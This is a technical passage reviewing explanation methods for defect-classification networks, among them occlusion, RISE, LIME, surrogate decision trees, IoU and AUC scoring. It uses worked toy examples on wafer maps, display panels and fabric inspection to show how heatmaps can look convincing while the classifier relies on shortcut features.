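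The result depends on the size of the patch. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) tested occlusion on everyday photographs 224 pixels wide, using a 64 × 64 pixel patch that moved 8 pixels at a time. That gives 21 positions in each direction, or 441 runs of the network per heatmap. A patch this large would cover the scratch and the track together. An 8 × 8 pixel patch could separate them, but it would hide only a small part of a scratch 60 pixels long, and the classifier might recognise the scratch from the rest. Every patch would then have a value near zero, even though the classifier depends on the scratch.

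In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) found this weakness when explaining classifiers of product reviews. A method that removed one word at a time missed many of the words that decision trees relied on, because removing a single word often left the prediction unchanged.

Occlusion suits wafer maps better than gradients do. If the covered dies are set to 1, the value for a die that passed, the heatmap shows how the probability would change if those dies had passed. Every altered map is also one that a factory could produce. But covering dies that already passed changes nothing. To find out whether a classifier needs the working dies in the middle of a Donut, an engineer would have to set them to 2, as if they had failed.

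In *CBAM-enhanced lightweight CNN for wafer map defect classification*, Khatun, Al Farid and colleagues (2026) use occlusion alongside Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. According to Jia and colleagues, their small network is 99.88% accurate on a balanced part of WM-811K. The paper describes its heatmaps but does not test whether they are faithful to the classifier.

### RISE

RISE, short for randomized input sampling for explanation, covers many places at once. It starts with a grid of 7 × 7 cells and switches each cell on or off at random with equal probability. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the image with soft edges, shifts it by a random number of pixels and uses it as a mask, so that the image goes dark wherever the mask is off. The classifier processes the masked image, and the software repeats all this with thousands of other masks. The heatmap value of pixel $i$ is

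$$H_i = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M_i]}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_n)\,M_{n,i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of masks, and $M_{n,i}$ is 1 if mask $n$ leaves pixel $i$ intact and 0 if it blacks the pixel out. The symbol $\odot$ means that the mask and image are multiplied pixel by pixel, and $\mathbb{E}[M_i]$ is the average mask value at pixel $i$, here 0.5. Each mask is weighted by the classifier's probability for the masked image. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, apart from the masks' soft edges, $H_i$ is the average probability over all masks that keep pixel $i$.

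Each mask requires a forward pass, one complete run of the network. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another, whereas a gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass. The extra computation is less of a problem for wafer maps. The classifier in *Enhancing Confidence and Interpretability of a CNN-Based Wafer Defect Classification Model* (2025) takes 0.067 milliseconds per map, so 4,000 passes would take about a quarter of a second.

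Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that some of their heatmaps are noisy because even thousands of masks are a small sample of the possible ones. The heatmaps are also as coarse as Grad-CAM maps with a 7 × 7 grid, so a thin scratch again appears as a blob.

### LIME, with three segments

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, divides the image into segments, patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. It makes many versions of the image with random segments switched off, which means that a fill such as grey replaces them, and records the classifier's probability for each version. It then fits a linear model to the results:

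$$g(z) = b + \sum_j w_j z_j$$

In this model, $z_j$ is 1 if segment $j$ is on and 0 if it is off, and the weight $w_j$ is the segment's value in the heatmap. The software chooses the constant $b$ and the weights to make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z)\big)^2$$

The factor $\pi(z)$ is larger for versions closer to the original image. The linear model is a stand-in model, a simple model fitted to approximate the network's outputs, here only for one image and its altered versions.

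Take the photograph of the scratch again. Suppose that segment A contains the left half of the scratch, B the right half and C only background. The classifier gives "scratch" a probability of 0.9 if at least one half is visible and 0.1 otherwise. Three segments make eight versions of the image. If all eight count equally, the weight of A is the average probability with A on minus the average with A off. With A on, the probability is always 0.9. With A off, two versions still show B and have 0.9, and two do not and have 0.1, so the average is 0.5. The weight of A is therefore 0.4. B has the same weight by symmetry, and C has a weight of 0 because the average is 0.7 whether it is on or off. The fitted model is

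$$g = 0.3 + 0.4\,z_A + 0.4\,z_B$$

The table compares this classifier with two others. In one, the probability starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.4 for each visible half. In the other, the probability is 0.9 if both halves are visible and 0.1 otherwise. Each entry lists the heatmap values for A, B and C.

| Classifier | Occlusion | RISE | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either half is enough | 0, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 |
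| Each half adds 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 |
| Both halves needed | 0.8, 0.8, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 |

LIME produces the same heatmap for all three classifiers. RISE gives the background a value of up to 0.7 although no classifier uses it, so only the differences between pixels are meaningful. The scratch is 0.2 above the background for every classifier, so software that stretches each heatmap to the same range of colours would draw three identical pictures. Occlusion produces different heatmaps for the three classifiers, but the heatmap is blank for the classifier that can detect the defect from either half of the scratch.

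The quality of the fit is another clue. The linear model matches the second classifier exactly, but for the first it gives the intact photograph an impossible probability of 1.1. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may not be faithful if the network is far from linear even near the image, and they suggest measuring the error of the fit and showing it to the user.

The weights also depend on how quickly $\pi$ falls with distance. If each switched-off segment halves a version's influence, the weight of A drops from 0.4 to 0.27 for the first classifier and rises to 0.53 for the third. If only the versions closest to the original count, LIME gives the same values as occlusion. Two engineers could therefore get different heatmaps from the same classifier and photograph if their software settings differ.

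A real image has more segments, and 50 segments have about 10¹⁵ combinations. LIME tries only a random sample of these, so repeated runs can differ. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty that comes from fitting the model.

A LIME map cannot show some features. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro", a decision that no single segment can explain. In a factory, the same problem could arise with a classifier that relies on the overall brightness of the picture.

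Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on review classifiers trained to use at most ten words for any one review, so the right answer was known. LIME found over 90% of the words the classifiers used. But a word can be deleted from a review without leaving a gap, whereas a region removed from an image has to be filled with something.

### Fills that look like defects

In *LIME*, a master's thesis on fabric inspection, Pereira (2024) measured how much the fill matters. The network draws a box around each defect it finds and classifies it as a colour stain, cut, hole or metal contamination. Pereira made 2,000 altered images with each of nine fills and compared the defects still visible with those the network reported. The table gives the results for five fills. Its last column shows mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the network misses defects or raises false alarms. The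 score was 0.95 on the unaltered photographs.

| Fill | Stains visible | Stains reported | Cuts visible | Cuts reported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 146 | 9,136 | 52 | 127 | 0.14 |
| Pink | 116 | 10,449 | 33 | 0 | 0.05 |
| White | 123 | 73 | 37 | 3,672 | 0.15 |
| Green | 125 | 155 | 43 | 29 | 0.43 |
| Best of five patterns | 108 | 232 | 44 | 127 | 0.62 |

The network classified black segments as stains and white ones as cuts. Suppose one segment of a photograph contains a real stain, and the network reports a stain whenever LIME blacks out a segment. The network then reports a stain in the original image and in every altered version, whether that version hides the stain or only clean fabric. Because the output never changes, LIME gives every segment a weight of zero, including the one with the stain.

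Even the best pattern more than doubled the number of reported stains. Pereira also retrained the network on altered images to teach it to ignore the fill. Training on these alone cut its score on the original photographs to 0.26, but training on both kinds raised it to 1.0. But the heatmaps then explain the retrained network, so they are useful only if the factory also deploys that network.

Pereira's thesis concerns fabric, and there is no comparable measurement for panels, but a black fill could pass for a dark spot on an OLED panel. Petsiuk and colleagues note that blurring introduces fewer false cues than a plain colour, but on a panel a blurred patch might resemble mura. On a wafer map, a fill of 0 looks like a hole in the wafer, and a fill of 2 looks like a cluster of failed dies. An engineer can easily check a fill by applying it to images of faultless products. If the classifier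 then labels them defective, the fill is unsuitable.

LIME is also slow. Pereira measured about six minutes per image with 1,000 altered versions, and 98% of that time went to making and classifying the versions. In a test on 20 images, using only 100 versions cut the time by 78%, but the overlap between the highlighted segments and the box the network had drawn fell from 31% to 22%.

*Enhancing Confidence and Interpretability of a CNN-Based Wafer Defect Classification Model* applies LIME to a network that is 97.8% accurate on six classes of WM-811K. It does not state what value replaced the switched-off segments, so a reader cannot tell whether the altered maps contained holes, working dies or something else.

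The paper also compares LIME with Grad-CAM and proposes their agreement as a sign of reliability. Its consensus score is 0.7 times the overlap of the two highlighted areas plus 0.3 times the correlation between the two maps. For correct predictions with high consensus, the overlap was 0.528 and the correlation 0.349, for a score of 0.47. Wrong predictions scored 0.22, but correct predictions with low consensus scored 0.24, so the score hardly separates them from the mistakes. The two methods can also agree for reasons unrelated to the network, such as a shared tendency to highlight large clusters.

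### A decision tree for a panel classifier

LIME fits a new stand-in model for every image, but a single decision tree can stand in for the network on all images. The tree is made up of yes-or-no questions, and each path through them ends in a class.

Lee, Jeon and Lee (2021), in *Explainable AI for domain experts*, applied this idea to a deep classifier of defects in images of TFT-LCD panels. They made heatmaps with methods based on layer-wise relevance propagation, fitted a decision tree to the network, and turned its predictions into readable text. The paper is one of the few on explaining a classifier of display defects. Combining these methods makes sense because a heatmap shows which part of an image matters to the network, but not which property of that part. If a heatmap highlights a scratch, for example, the network could have responded to its length, contrast or direction.

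A decision tree could name the property, for example by testing whether a mark is at least five times as long as it is wide. Software could then turn the result into the sentence "Scratch, because the mark is long and narrow." An inspector can check the mark's shape with a ruler. But the sentence explains how the tree reached the label, and the network may have reached it differently.

The abstract concludes that experts can obtain "reliability and explanatory ability" from the analysis. It gives no figures for the network's accuracy or for how often the tree agrees with the network. It also does not specify what the tree measures or mention a test in which experts used the explanations. On this evidence, all three kinds of explanation can be produced for panel images, but whether they are faithful or useful is unknown.

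### What 95% fidelity leaves open

The usual measure of a stand-in model is its fidelity, the rate at which it agrees with the network. If $f(x_i)$ is now the class that the network assigns to image $i$ and $g(x_i)$ is the class that the stand-in assigns, then over $n$ images

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{number of images with } g(x_i) = f(x_i)}{n}$$

Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares a model with the correct labels. A good stand-in has to copy the network's mistakes as well.

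When one class dominates, a stand-in model can have high fidelity and still explain almost nothing. On the labelled maps of WM-811K, a stand-in that always predicts "none" would agree with an accurate network about 85% of the time without giving any reason for the network's predictions.

Balanced classes do not solve the problem. Suppose the faint band from the earlier camera example appears in 475 of 500 photographs of panels with scratches and 25 of 500 photographs of panels with particles. The network labels a photograph "scratch" whenever it contains the band, while the tree does so whenever the mark is long and narrow, which is true of all the scratches and none of the particles.

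| Photographs | Number | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch with band | 475 | Scratch | Scratch |
| Scratch without band | 25 | Particle | Scratch |
| Particle with band | 25 | Scratch | Particle |
| Particle without band | 475 | Particle | Particle |

The tree and the network agree on 950 of the 1,000 photographs, so the fidelity is 95%, but they use no feature in common. An inspector reading the tree would conclude that the network recognises long, narrow marks, which is plausible but false. If the factory replaces the camera and the band disappears, the network labels every panel "particle" and the fidelity falls to 50%.

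Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately created a similar situation. They added ten meaningless features to product reviews that helped predict the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then selected pairs of classifiers whose accuracy differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points on the validation data but by at least 5 points on the test data.

Agreement between the tree and the network is stronger evidence on images where the possible reasons would lead to different classifications. In the example, these are the 50 photographs in the middle rows of the table, and the tree disagrees with the network on all of them. An engineer who suspects that the network relies on the band could also add it to some images, remove it from others, and measure fidelity on those images alone.

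### Models that need no separate explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), arguing that when a decision has serious consequences, people should use a model whose actual steps they can read. A stand-in cannot match the network completely, she argued, because it would then be the same model and nobody would need the network. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong about the rest, and even where the outputs agree, it may use different features. She also objected that heatmaps show which part of an image matters but not what the network does with it. She called it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially for data whose features already have a meaning.

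The usual objection to using a readable model instead is that it is less accurate. Lee and colleagues, for example, assume that deep learning involves a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A convolutional network learns its own features from labelled images, while the designer of a readable model normally has to decide in advance what to measure. This is hard for mura because it has no definite border. If the readable model mislabels more panels, the factory scraps more good panels or misses more faults.

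Wafer maps suit Rudin's argument well, because each cell already has a meaning and engineers define the classes by shape. Park and Kim (2025), in *Fuzzy Inference System for Interpretable Classification of Wafer Map Defect Patterns*, built a classifier from quantities such as the density of failures in the central zone. A fuzzy inference system applies if-then rules whose conditions can be partly true. For example, a map's central density might count as "high" to a degree of 0.8 and its edge density as "low" to a degree of 0.9. The rule "if the centre is high and the edge is low, then Center" might then apply to a degree of 0.8, the smaller of the two. An engineer can see which rule decided the label and change that rule if it is wrong.

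The idea has a long history in related factories. Chen and Spanos (1995) described building such systems for semiconductor processes from expert knowledge or designed experiments. *A Pattern Classification of HDD (Hard Disk Drive) Defect Distribution* (2005) used five measurements to sort hard disk defects into six patterns.

On single-pattern wafer maps from WM-811K, Park and Kim report 99.20% accuracy for the fuzzy system, 91.63% for a neural network that used the measured quantities, and 81.06% for a convolutional network. If these figures were typical, the argument that convolutional networks are more accurate would fail for wafer maps.

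There are two reasons to doubt this comparison. First, the convolutional network did unusually badly. Others on WM-811K reach 97.8% or more, though on different selections of maps. Second, Park and Kim had experts revise the labels, and if the experts judged the maps by the same shapes that the rules measure, the revision would favour the rules. Some revision is reasonable. *Zero-Shot Multi-Class Wafer Map Classification with Rule-Ordered Prompts for Large Multimodal Models* (2026) shows a map labelled Scratch whose mark is short and touches the edge, so an edge or local pattern would be just as plausible. But the labels chosen in such cases affect which classifier looks more accurate. A fair comparison would train a strong convolutional network on the revised labels and have experts label the test maps without knowing the rules. The result does make it credible that readable rules can classify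 clear wafer patterns very well, but it doesn't show that they beat a good network.

In *COFA*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep the network and use explanations to train it. Their counterfactual explanations identify changes to the input that would lead to a different prediction. For example, if the working dies in the middle of a Donut map were changed to failed ones, the classifier might predict Center. This reveals the role of the working dies, which integrated gradients miss if the baseline is a faultless wafer. *COFA* first searches for the pixels whose adjustment could change the prediction, then refines the classifier by giving them more weight.

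Feng and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.125% on WM-811K and 92.544% on MixedWM38, which includes maps with several patterns at once, and say that COFA beat other attention methods by more than 5%. These results weaken the idea that explanation must reduce accuracy, but they do not answer Rudin's objection, because the refined classifier is still a network whose steps nobody can read.

The changed pixels may not make sense to an engineer either. Feng and colleagues looked for "imperceptible" features, and Petsiuk and colleagues warn that altering pixels independently can shift a network's output sharply for no visible reason. Changing a few scattered dies might flip a label even though no fault in the factory would produce that pattern. The higher accuracy also doesn't prove that COFA found the real reasons for the original predictions, since extra training could raise accuracy by itself.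 Repeating the refinement with randomly chosen pixels would show how much of the gain came from the explanations.

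## What an expert can check by comparing a heatmap with the defect

Most people judge a heatmap by comparing it with the defect. An inspector who sees a bright streak on a scratch will probably conclude that the classifier recognised the scratch. Written out, the argument is:

- The heatmap shows which part of the image led to the decision.
- That part is the scratch.
- So the classifier chose its label because of the scratch.

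With the photograph, the heatmap and some knowledge of scratches, the inspector can check only whether the highlighted part is the scratch. The inspector can't check whether the heatmap shows what led to the decision, because that depends on the network, which appears in neither picture. The same heatmap could have come from a different network or been drawn by hand.

A faithful heatmap would highlight the scratch only if the network had used the scratch. The inspector was trying to find out whether it had, so the match between the heatmap and the scratch is not by itself evidence that the method works.

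The conclusion can be false even if the heatmap is faithful and lies exactly on the defect, because a heatmap does not show which property of the highlighted area the classifier used.

### Brightness instead of shape

Suppose all scratches in a factory's training photographs are brighter than the panel and all particles are darker. A network could then learn to tell them apart by brightness and ignore shape. The table compares such a network with one that uses shape.

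| Mark on the panel | Network that uses shape | Network that uses brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Bright line | Scratch | Scratch |
| Dark round spot | Particle | Particle |
| Dark line | Scratch | Particle |
| Bright round spot | Particle | Scratch |

Both networks label the bright line "scratch", and a faithful heatmap for either would highlight the line, because covering it removes both its shape and its brightness. The inspector would therefore find both heatmaps convincing. If a change in lighting then made scratches look dark, the network that relies on brightness would start labeling them as particles, but its heatmaps would still highlight the scratches.

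An engineer can tell the two networks apart by darkening the line in a photograph without changing its outline, then running the classifier again. The original heatmap can't provide this result because it depends on how the classifier responds to the altered image.

### Evidence from what is missing

The full ring on an Edge-Ring wafer contains every edge cluster that an Edge-Loc wafer could have, so the failed cluster alone cannot distinguish the two classes. An Edge-Loc wafer differs in having working dies elsewhere on the rim. A classifier that separates the classes correctly has to use some of those working dies, even if only the ones at either end of the cluster.

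A heatmap that explained why the classifier chose Edge-Loc over Edge-Ring would therefore highlight working dies. An expert would probably call it wrong and prefer one that highlighted the cluster. As with the middle of a Donut, changing the working dies to failed ones would show whether they mattered to the classifier's choice.

Heatmaps for the class "none" are even harder to check, because the evidence for this class is the absence of any pattern on the wafer. Khatun and colleagues describe their Grad-CAM maps for it as largely diffuse. An expert has no defect to compare these maps with, so almost any heatmap, including a diffuse one, would seem reasonable.

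### Counting failed dies

A classifier might also rely on a total. Suppose that Center maps in the training data usually had more failed dies than the other maps, and that the network learned to compute its score for Center by counting failures. If $x_i$ is 1 for a die that passed and 2 for a die that failed, the score is

$$S = \sum_{i} (x_i - 1)$$

where the sum runs over all dies. With a faultless wafer as the baseline, integrated gradients give every failed die a value of 1 and every working die a value of 0. The heatmap is thus an exact copy of the failed dies. If they form a cluster in the centre, so does the heatmap, and an expert would conclude that the network had recognised a central cluster. But the score would be the same if those failures were at the edge or scattered over the wafer.

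The heatmap is correct because each failed die added 1 to the score, but the shape visible in it is not evidence that the network detected that shape.

A plain gradient map would have the same value at every die, working or failed, because one more failure anywhere raises the score by the same amount. An expert might dismiss this map as useless, but it is the better clue to how this classifier works. A more direct test is to shuffle the failed dies at random. If the classifier still outputs "Center", its prediction did not depend on the cluster.

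### How wafer papers argue from appearance

*Enhancing Confidence and Interpretability of a CNN-Based Wafer Defect Classification Model* draws conclusions about its network by comparing Grad-CAM maps for right and wrong predictions. The maps tended to highlight the centre of the defect when the prediction was right, and the edges or surrounding noise when it was wrong. LIME usually outlined the densest part of the failures and left out the normal areas near the rim, so the paper concludes that those areas had little effect on the predictions. That conclusion is risky because working dies on the rim can determine the label, as the Edge-Loc example shows.

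The paper also uses heatmaps to explain individual mistakes. The network labelled one Edge-Loc map "Scratch", and Grad-CAM highlighted a pattern at the bottom of the wafer, which the paper says caused the error. The network labelled another Edge-Loc map "Random", and LIME outlined an irregular pattern in the middle. The paper says this "proves" that the network relied too much on noise, but then attributes the confusion between Edge-Loc and Random to similar features in the periphery. The heatmap was evidently compatible with both explanations. Replacing the irregular pattern with working dies and running the network again would have tested the first explanation.

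The paper's numerical support for reading the heatmaps this way is its consensus score for Grad-CAM and LIME, which hardly separates correct predictions with low consensus from wrong predictions. The score has two parts, overlap and correlation. These correct predictions had a smaller overlap than the wrong ones (0.284 against 0.319) but a higher correlation (0.145 against 0.002). The larger overlap for correct predictions with high consensus is expected, because the paper grouped them by consensus.

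The paper describes correct predictions with low consensus as having an "unclear rationale" and gives a Donut map as an example. But the two methods measure different things. They could disagree about a Donut because one highlights the ring and the other includes the working dies inside it, even if the network consistently used both the ring and the dies.

Khatun and colleagues have a stronger case because they compare three methods on all nine classes. They report that Grad-CAM highlights the general area of each pattern, integrated gradients trace its finer structure, and occluding the same places lowers the class score most. They conclude that the classifier relies on structures a human inspector would use "rather than spurious background cues".

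Occlusion is the most persuasive part of this argument because it changes the image and measures the effect. If covering a group of failed dies lowers the score, the network responded to something there. But the classifier that only counts failures would pass the same test, since replacing a dense cluster with working dies would lower its score more than replacing a sparse one. Its integrated gradients heatmap would reproduce the failed dies, and Grad-CAM would also highlight the cluster if the final layer measured how many dies had failed in each area. All three methods would therefore agree even though the classifier ignores the shape of the pattern.

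A heatmap can look convincing without showing which feature of the defect the classifier learned, as the Donut class illustrates. Khatun and colleagues used only maps that were originally 26 × 26 dies, and by their count just one of these was a Donut. They used a second network to generate about 2,000 more by adding small random changes to its compressed representation of real maps. A classifier trained on these could learn the ring shape or a peculiarity of that single wafer, such as a thicker patch on one side of the ring, and the heatmap would lie on the ring in either case.

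The Grad-CAM maps are also too coarse to show that the network had detected a thin line, because the network's final grid has 4 × 4 cells, each about six and a half dies wide.

The paper reports in one sentence that its faithfulness tests (insertion and deletion curves, and tests with randomised network weights) "exhibited the expected behavior", but it gives neither the curves nor any numbers. It also concludes that the explanations make the classifier more trustworthy for wafer screening, but only experiments with inspectors could show whether the heatmaps lead to better decisions.

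### When the heatmap misses the defect

Looking at heatmaps is better for finding faults in a classifier than for ruling them out. For example, *Defect Detection in Printed Circuit Boards Using Semi-Supervised Learning* (2023) compares two networks on difficult defects such as thin scratches and small pinholes. One network gave three defective boards probabilities of 0.16, 0.33 and 0.13 of being defective, and its Grad-CAM maps highlighted the wrong places. The other network gave the same boards probabilities of 0.62, 1.00 and 0.89, and its maps highlighted the defects.

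In these cases the wrong labels had already revealed the problem, and the heatmaps only suggested a reason for it. A heatmap is more valuable when the label is right but the highlighted area is outside the defect, because the accuracy figures would not reveal this problem.

A heatmap that misses the defect and one that matches it are not equally informative. Suppose that 20 of 100 classifiers rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label but is not the defect. The heatmap lies on the defect for 95% of the sound classifiers and 60% of those that rely on a shortcut. The 60% could be that high because some shortcuts are right next to the defect, or because the heatmap method tends to highlight conspicuous shapes.

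| | Heatmap on the defect | Heatmap off the defect |
|---|---|---|
| Sound classifiers | 76 | 4 |
| Classifiers that use a shortcut | 12 | 8 |

In an invented example, an engineer thinks before seeing the heatmap that there is a 20% chance the classifier relies on a shortcut. If the heatmap lies on the defect, that chance falls only to about 14% (12 in 88). If it misses the defect, the chance rises to about 67% (8 in 12). In general, a match gives little reassurance if heatmaps often land on the defect even when the classifier relies on a shortcut.

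Looking at more images may not help much. If a method highlights conspicuous shapes regardless of what the network does, it will highlight the scratch in each of a hundred images, and the engineer will learn little more from them than from one.

A miss also needs investigating before anyone concludes that the classifier is at fault. The heatmap may be unfaithful, someone may have marked the defect incorrectly, or the classifier may have relied on the absence of a feature, as with the working dies on an Edge-Loc wafer. Covering or altering the highlighted area and running the classifier again would help distinguish these possibilities.

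### Intersection over union

Whether a heatmap lies on a defect is partly a matter of opinion, so researchers often measure it. The most common measure is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap score from the comparison of Grad-CAM and RA-CAM. If $H$ is the set of highlighted pixels and $D$ is the set of pixels that people marked as the defect, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap D|}{|H \cup D|}$$

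An IoU of 1 means that the two areas coincide exactly, and 0 means that they do not touch.

A low IoU does not always mean that the heatmap is in the wrong place. Take the 7 × 7 Grad-CAM grid from earlier, whose cells each cover 32 × 32 pixels. If a defect of 8 × 8 pixels lies inside one cell and the heatmap highlights exactly that cell, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{8 \times 8}{32 \times 32} = \frac{64}{1024} \approx 0.06$$

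This is the highest IoU that highlighting whole cells can give for this defect, since any other single cell would score 0. If the scratch from the earlier example, 60 pixels long and 2 pixels wide, lies across two cells and the heatmap highlights both, the IoU is again about 0.06.

Enlarging the grid by interpolation does not solve this. Highlighting only the brightest pixels would shrink the highlighted area, but when only one cell is bright, those pixels are in the middle of the cell. A small defect in the corner of the cell would then be outside the highlighted area, and the IoU would fall to 0.

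The choice of cut-off also affects the score for sharper heatmaps. Suppose a defect has 64 pixels. The heatmap has a value of 1 at 64 pixels, 48 of them on the defect, and 0.5 at another 192 pixels, which include the other 16 defect pixels. If the cut-off is 0.6, the IoU is 48/80, or 0.60. If it is 0.4, the IoU is 64/256, or 0.25. Because the same heatmap can get such different scores, an IoU is hard to interpret unless the cut-off is reported with it.

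On wafer maps, IoU doesn't measure the shapes that define the classes. Suppose an Edge-Ring pattern fills the outer tenth of the wafer's radius, which is 19% of the wafer's area. A heatmap that highlights the whole wafer has an IoU of 0.19. A heatmap that highlights only a quarter of the ring has a higher IoU, 0.25, although its shape is typical of Edge-Loc. Tolani cites a *Scientific Reports* paper on this subject, *Geometry-aware localization evaluation of Grad-CAM for wafer map defect classification* (2026).

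Even a perfect IoU would not show that the network recognised the pattern. If an expert marks all the failed dies in a cluster and no other dies on the wafer failed, the counting classifier's heatmap has an IoU of 1. For the Edge-Loc wafer, a heatmap that faithfully highlighted the working dies that ruled out Edge-Ring would have an IoU of 0.

### A patent application that scores heatmaps by overlap

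Equipment makers have also considered using overlap to check classifiers. Zhang, He and Venkataraman (2022), in *Interpretable Deep Learning-Based Defect Detection and Classification*, describe such a method for semiconductor images. This is a US patent application by KLA Corporation, a large maker of inspection equipment for chip factories. The method has five steps:

1. A network detects and classifies defects in images, for example from an electron microscope.
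2. The software applies layer-wise relevance propagation, starting from the probability of the class that the user wants to investigate.
3. This produces a heatmap, which the software can scale to values between 0 and 255.
4. The software computes the mean IoU between the heatmap and the annotation that people gave the image.
5. It uses the heatmap and the score to identify the part of the image that contributed to the classification. A threshold on the score picks out images that people may have annotated wrongly.

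In the proposed interface, the user views the heatmap over the image and decides whether it seems acceptable. If it does, the user saves the image as reviewed. If not, the score helps the user find the annotations that caused the problem. An image therefore passes review if its heatmap is plausible, and the procedure does not test whether the heatmap is faithful.

It is sensible to use a low score to select images for a second look, because wrong annotations are common and checking every image takes a lot of work. Deciding what to do with the selected images is harder. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the user can change an annotation if an area without a defect contributed to the detection. That is right if the annotator missed part of the defect. But if the annotation was correct and the network relied on a nearby metal track, changing the annotation to fit the heatmap would hide the network's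 fault and train the next network to repeat it.

A network can also misclassify an image when the overlap score is high. This happened in one of the application's examples because people had labeled some shifted structures in the training images as twisted. The network had apparently used the right part of the image but learned the wrong label for it.

The application does not specify what the mean IoU averages. In image segmentation, the mean is commonly taken over the IoU of the object and the IoU of the background. For the 8 × 8 pixel defect in one highlighted cell, the background has an IoU of 0.98 because most of the photograph is neither defective nor highlighted. The mean is therefore 0.52, although the IoU of the defect alone is 0.06. With a threshold of 0.5, the choice of definition would determine whether the image passes or is sent for review.

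Zhang and colleagues allow for other methods, including Grad-CAM, but prefer layer-wise relevance propagation because its heatmaps show more detail. They also note that removing noise from the images first improves the heatmaps' overlap with the defects. These are reasons to expect heatmaps that look better and locate defects more accurately, but they don't bear directly on faithfulness. The application uses the simple proportional rule, without the safeguard of the epsilon rule. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the method could cut inspection setup time by about 20%, but they report no experiment to support this.

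### Tests against expert marks on wafer maps

Two papers from the same research group measured how well heatmaps on WM-811K match areas people had marked. *ABIGX* (Zhuo, Qian and colleagues, 2023) trained a convolutional network on normal maps and four defect classes: Center, Edge-Loc, Edge-Ring and Scratch. Its method, also called ABIGX, is a form of integrated gradients that adapts the baseline to the image. To create the baseline, it makes limited changes to a failing map so that the network's internal representation of the map is as close as possible to the average for normal maps.

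In the later paper, Zhuo and Ge tested IG², which also derives its baseline from the network and the image. Their network was over 98.5% accurate on 19,000 maps selected from all nine classes.

Both papers outline the marked areas in red. Zhuo and Ge describe theirs as "based on expert knowledge", and they marked no area for Random or None. In describing its wafer experiment, *ABIGX* calls the outlined pixels the "ground-truth root pixels" but does not say who chose them. The term is misleading because failed dies result from a process fault rather than cause it. The outlines show where an expert sees the pattern, but the network may have used only part of it or something outside it.

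The main score in both papers is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen marked pixel has a higher heatmap value than a randomly chosen unmarked pixel, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(h_{\text{marked}} > h_{\text{unmarked}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(h_{\text{marked}} = h_{\text{unmarked}})$$

Random values would have an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. The AUC needs no cut-off, and it penalizes coarse heatmaps much less than IoU does. For the 8 × 8 pixel defect inside one highlighted cell, the IoU is 0.06 but the AUC is 0.99, because only about 2% of the unmarked pixels are in the highlighted cell.

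The papers also add up the heatmap values on the marked pixels. If all the values in a heatmap add up to 1, this sum is the share that falls on the marked area. The table gives both scores for some of the methods. Expected integrated gradients averages integrated gradients over many baselines, here normal wafer maps. DeepLIFT compares the activity inside the network for the image with that for a reference image. DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT to approximate a game-theory method for dividing credit.

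| Method | *ABIGX*: AUC | *ABIGX*: sum on marks | IG² paper: AUC | IG² paper: sum on marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.571 | 0.298 | 0.570 | 0.226 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.814 | 0.477 | 0.732 | 0.342 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.812 | 0.541 | – | – |
| ABIGX | 0.839 | 0.524 | – | – |
| Expected integrated gradients | – | – | 0.850 | 0.488 |
| DeepSHAP | – | – | 0.863 | 0.528 |
| IG² | – | – | 0.849 | 0.551 |

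Each new method came first on one of the two scores but not the other. ABIGX had the highest AUC in its test, but DeepLIFT placed slightly more of its heatmap's value on the marks. IG² placed the most of its heatmap's value on the marks in its test, but its AUC was slightly below those of DeepSHAP and expected integrated gradients. Plain gradients came last in both tests, with an AUC not far above chance. They may still have represented the network faithfully, because a gradient shows where a change would affect the network's output, and that can include working dies outside the pattern.

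The choice of baseline had a large effect on the AUC. Zhuo and Ge compared three baselines, using the same network and a straight path from baseline to image. The AUC was 0.732 with a black image, 0.810 with training maps and 0.845 with the baseline from IG². The network's decisions did not change, so the scores rose because the heatmaps explained why the wafer map differs from a normal wafer instead of why it differs from an empty image.

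Zhuo and colleagues say they want to explain why a network classifies a sample as faulty rather than normal. They regard differences between faults as a source of error in this explanation. The path that integrated gradients follows from a normal sample to a faulty one can pass through images that the network assigns to a different fault, and the gradients there may have little to do with the difference between faulty and normal. ABIGX is designed to avoid such images.

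However, an engineer who wants to know why a classifier labeled a wafer Edge-Loc and not Scratch needs to see what distinguishes the two faults. The answer might depend on a quarter of the marked pixels, such as those where the cluster is unusually wide. A heatmap that highlighted exactly those pixels would have an IoU of only 0.25, lower than that of a heatmap highlighting the entire cluster.

*ABIGX* also includes a test on the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant where the variables responsible for each fault are known. Plain gradients identified those variables slightly better than ABIGX did for a neural network that classified faults, with an AUC of 0.573 against 0.557. However, removing the variables that ABIGX ranked highest changed the network's output more. Integrated gradients scored 0.415, which is worse than chance. One possible reason is that a fault soon affects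 other parts of a plant, so a classifier can recognise it by its consequences. A faithful explanation would then highlight those consequences instead of the cause and score badly.

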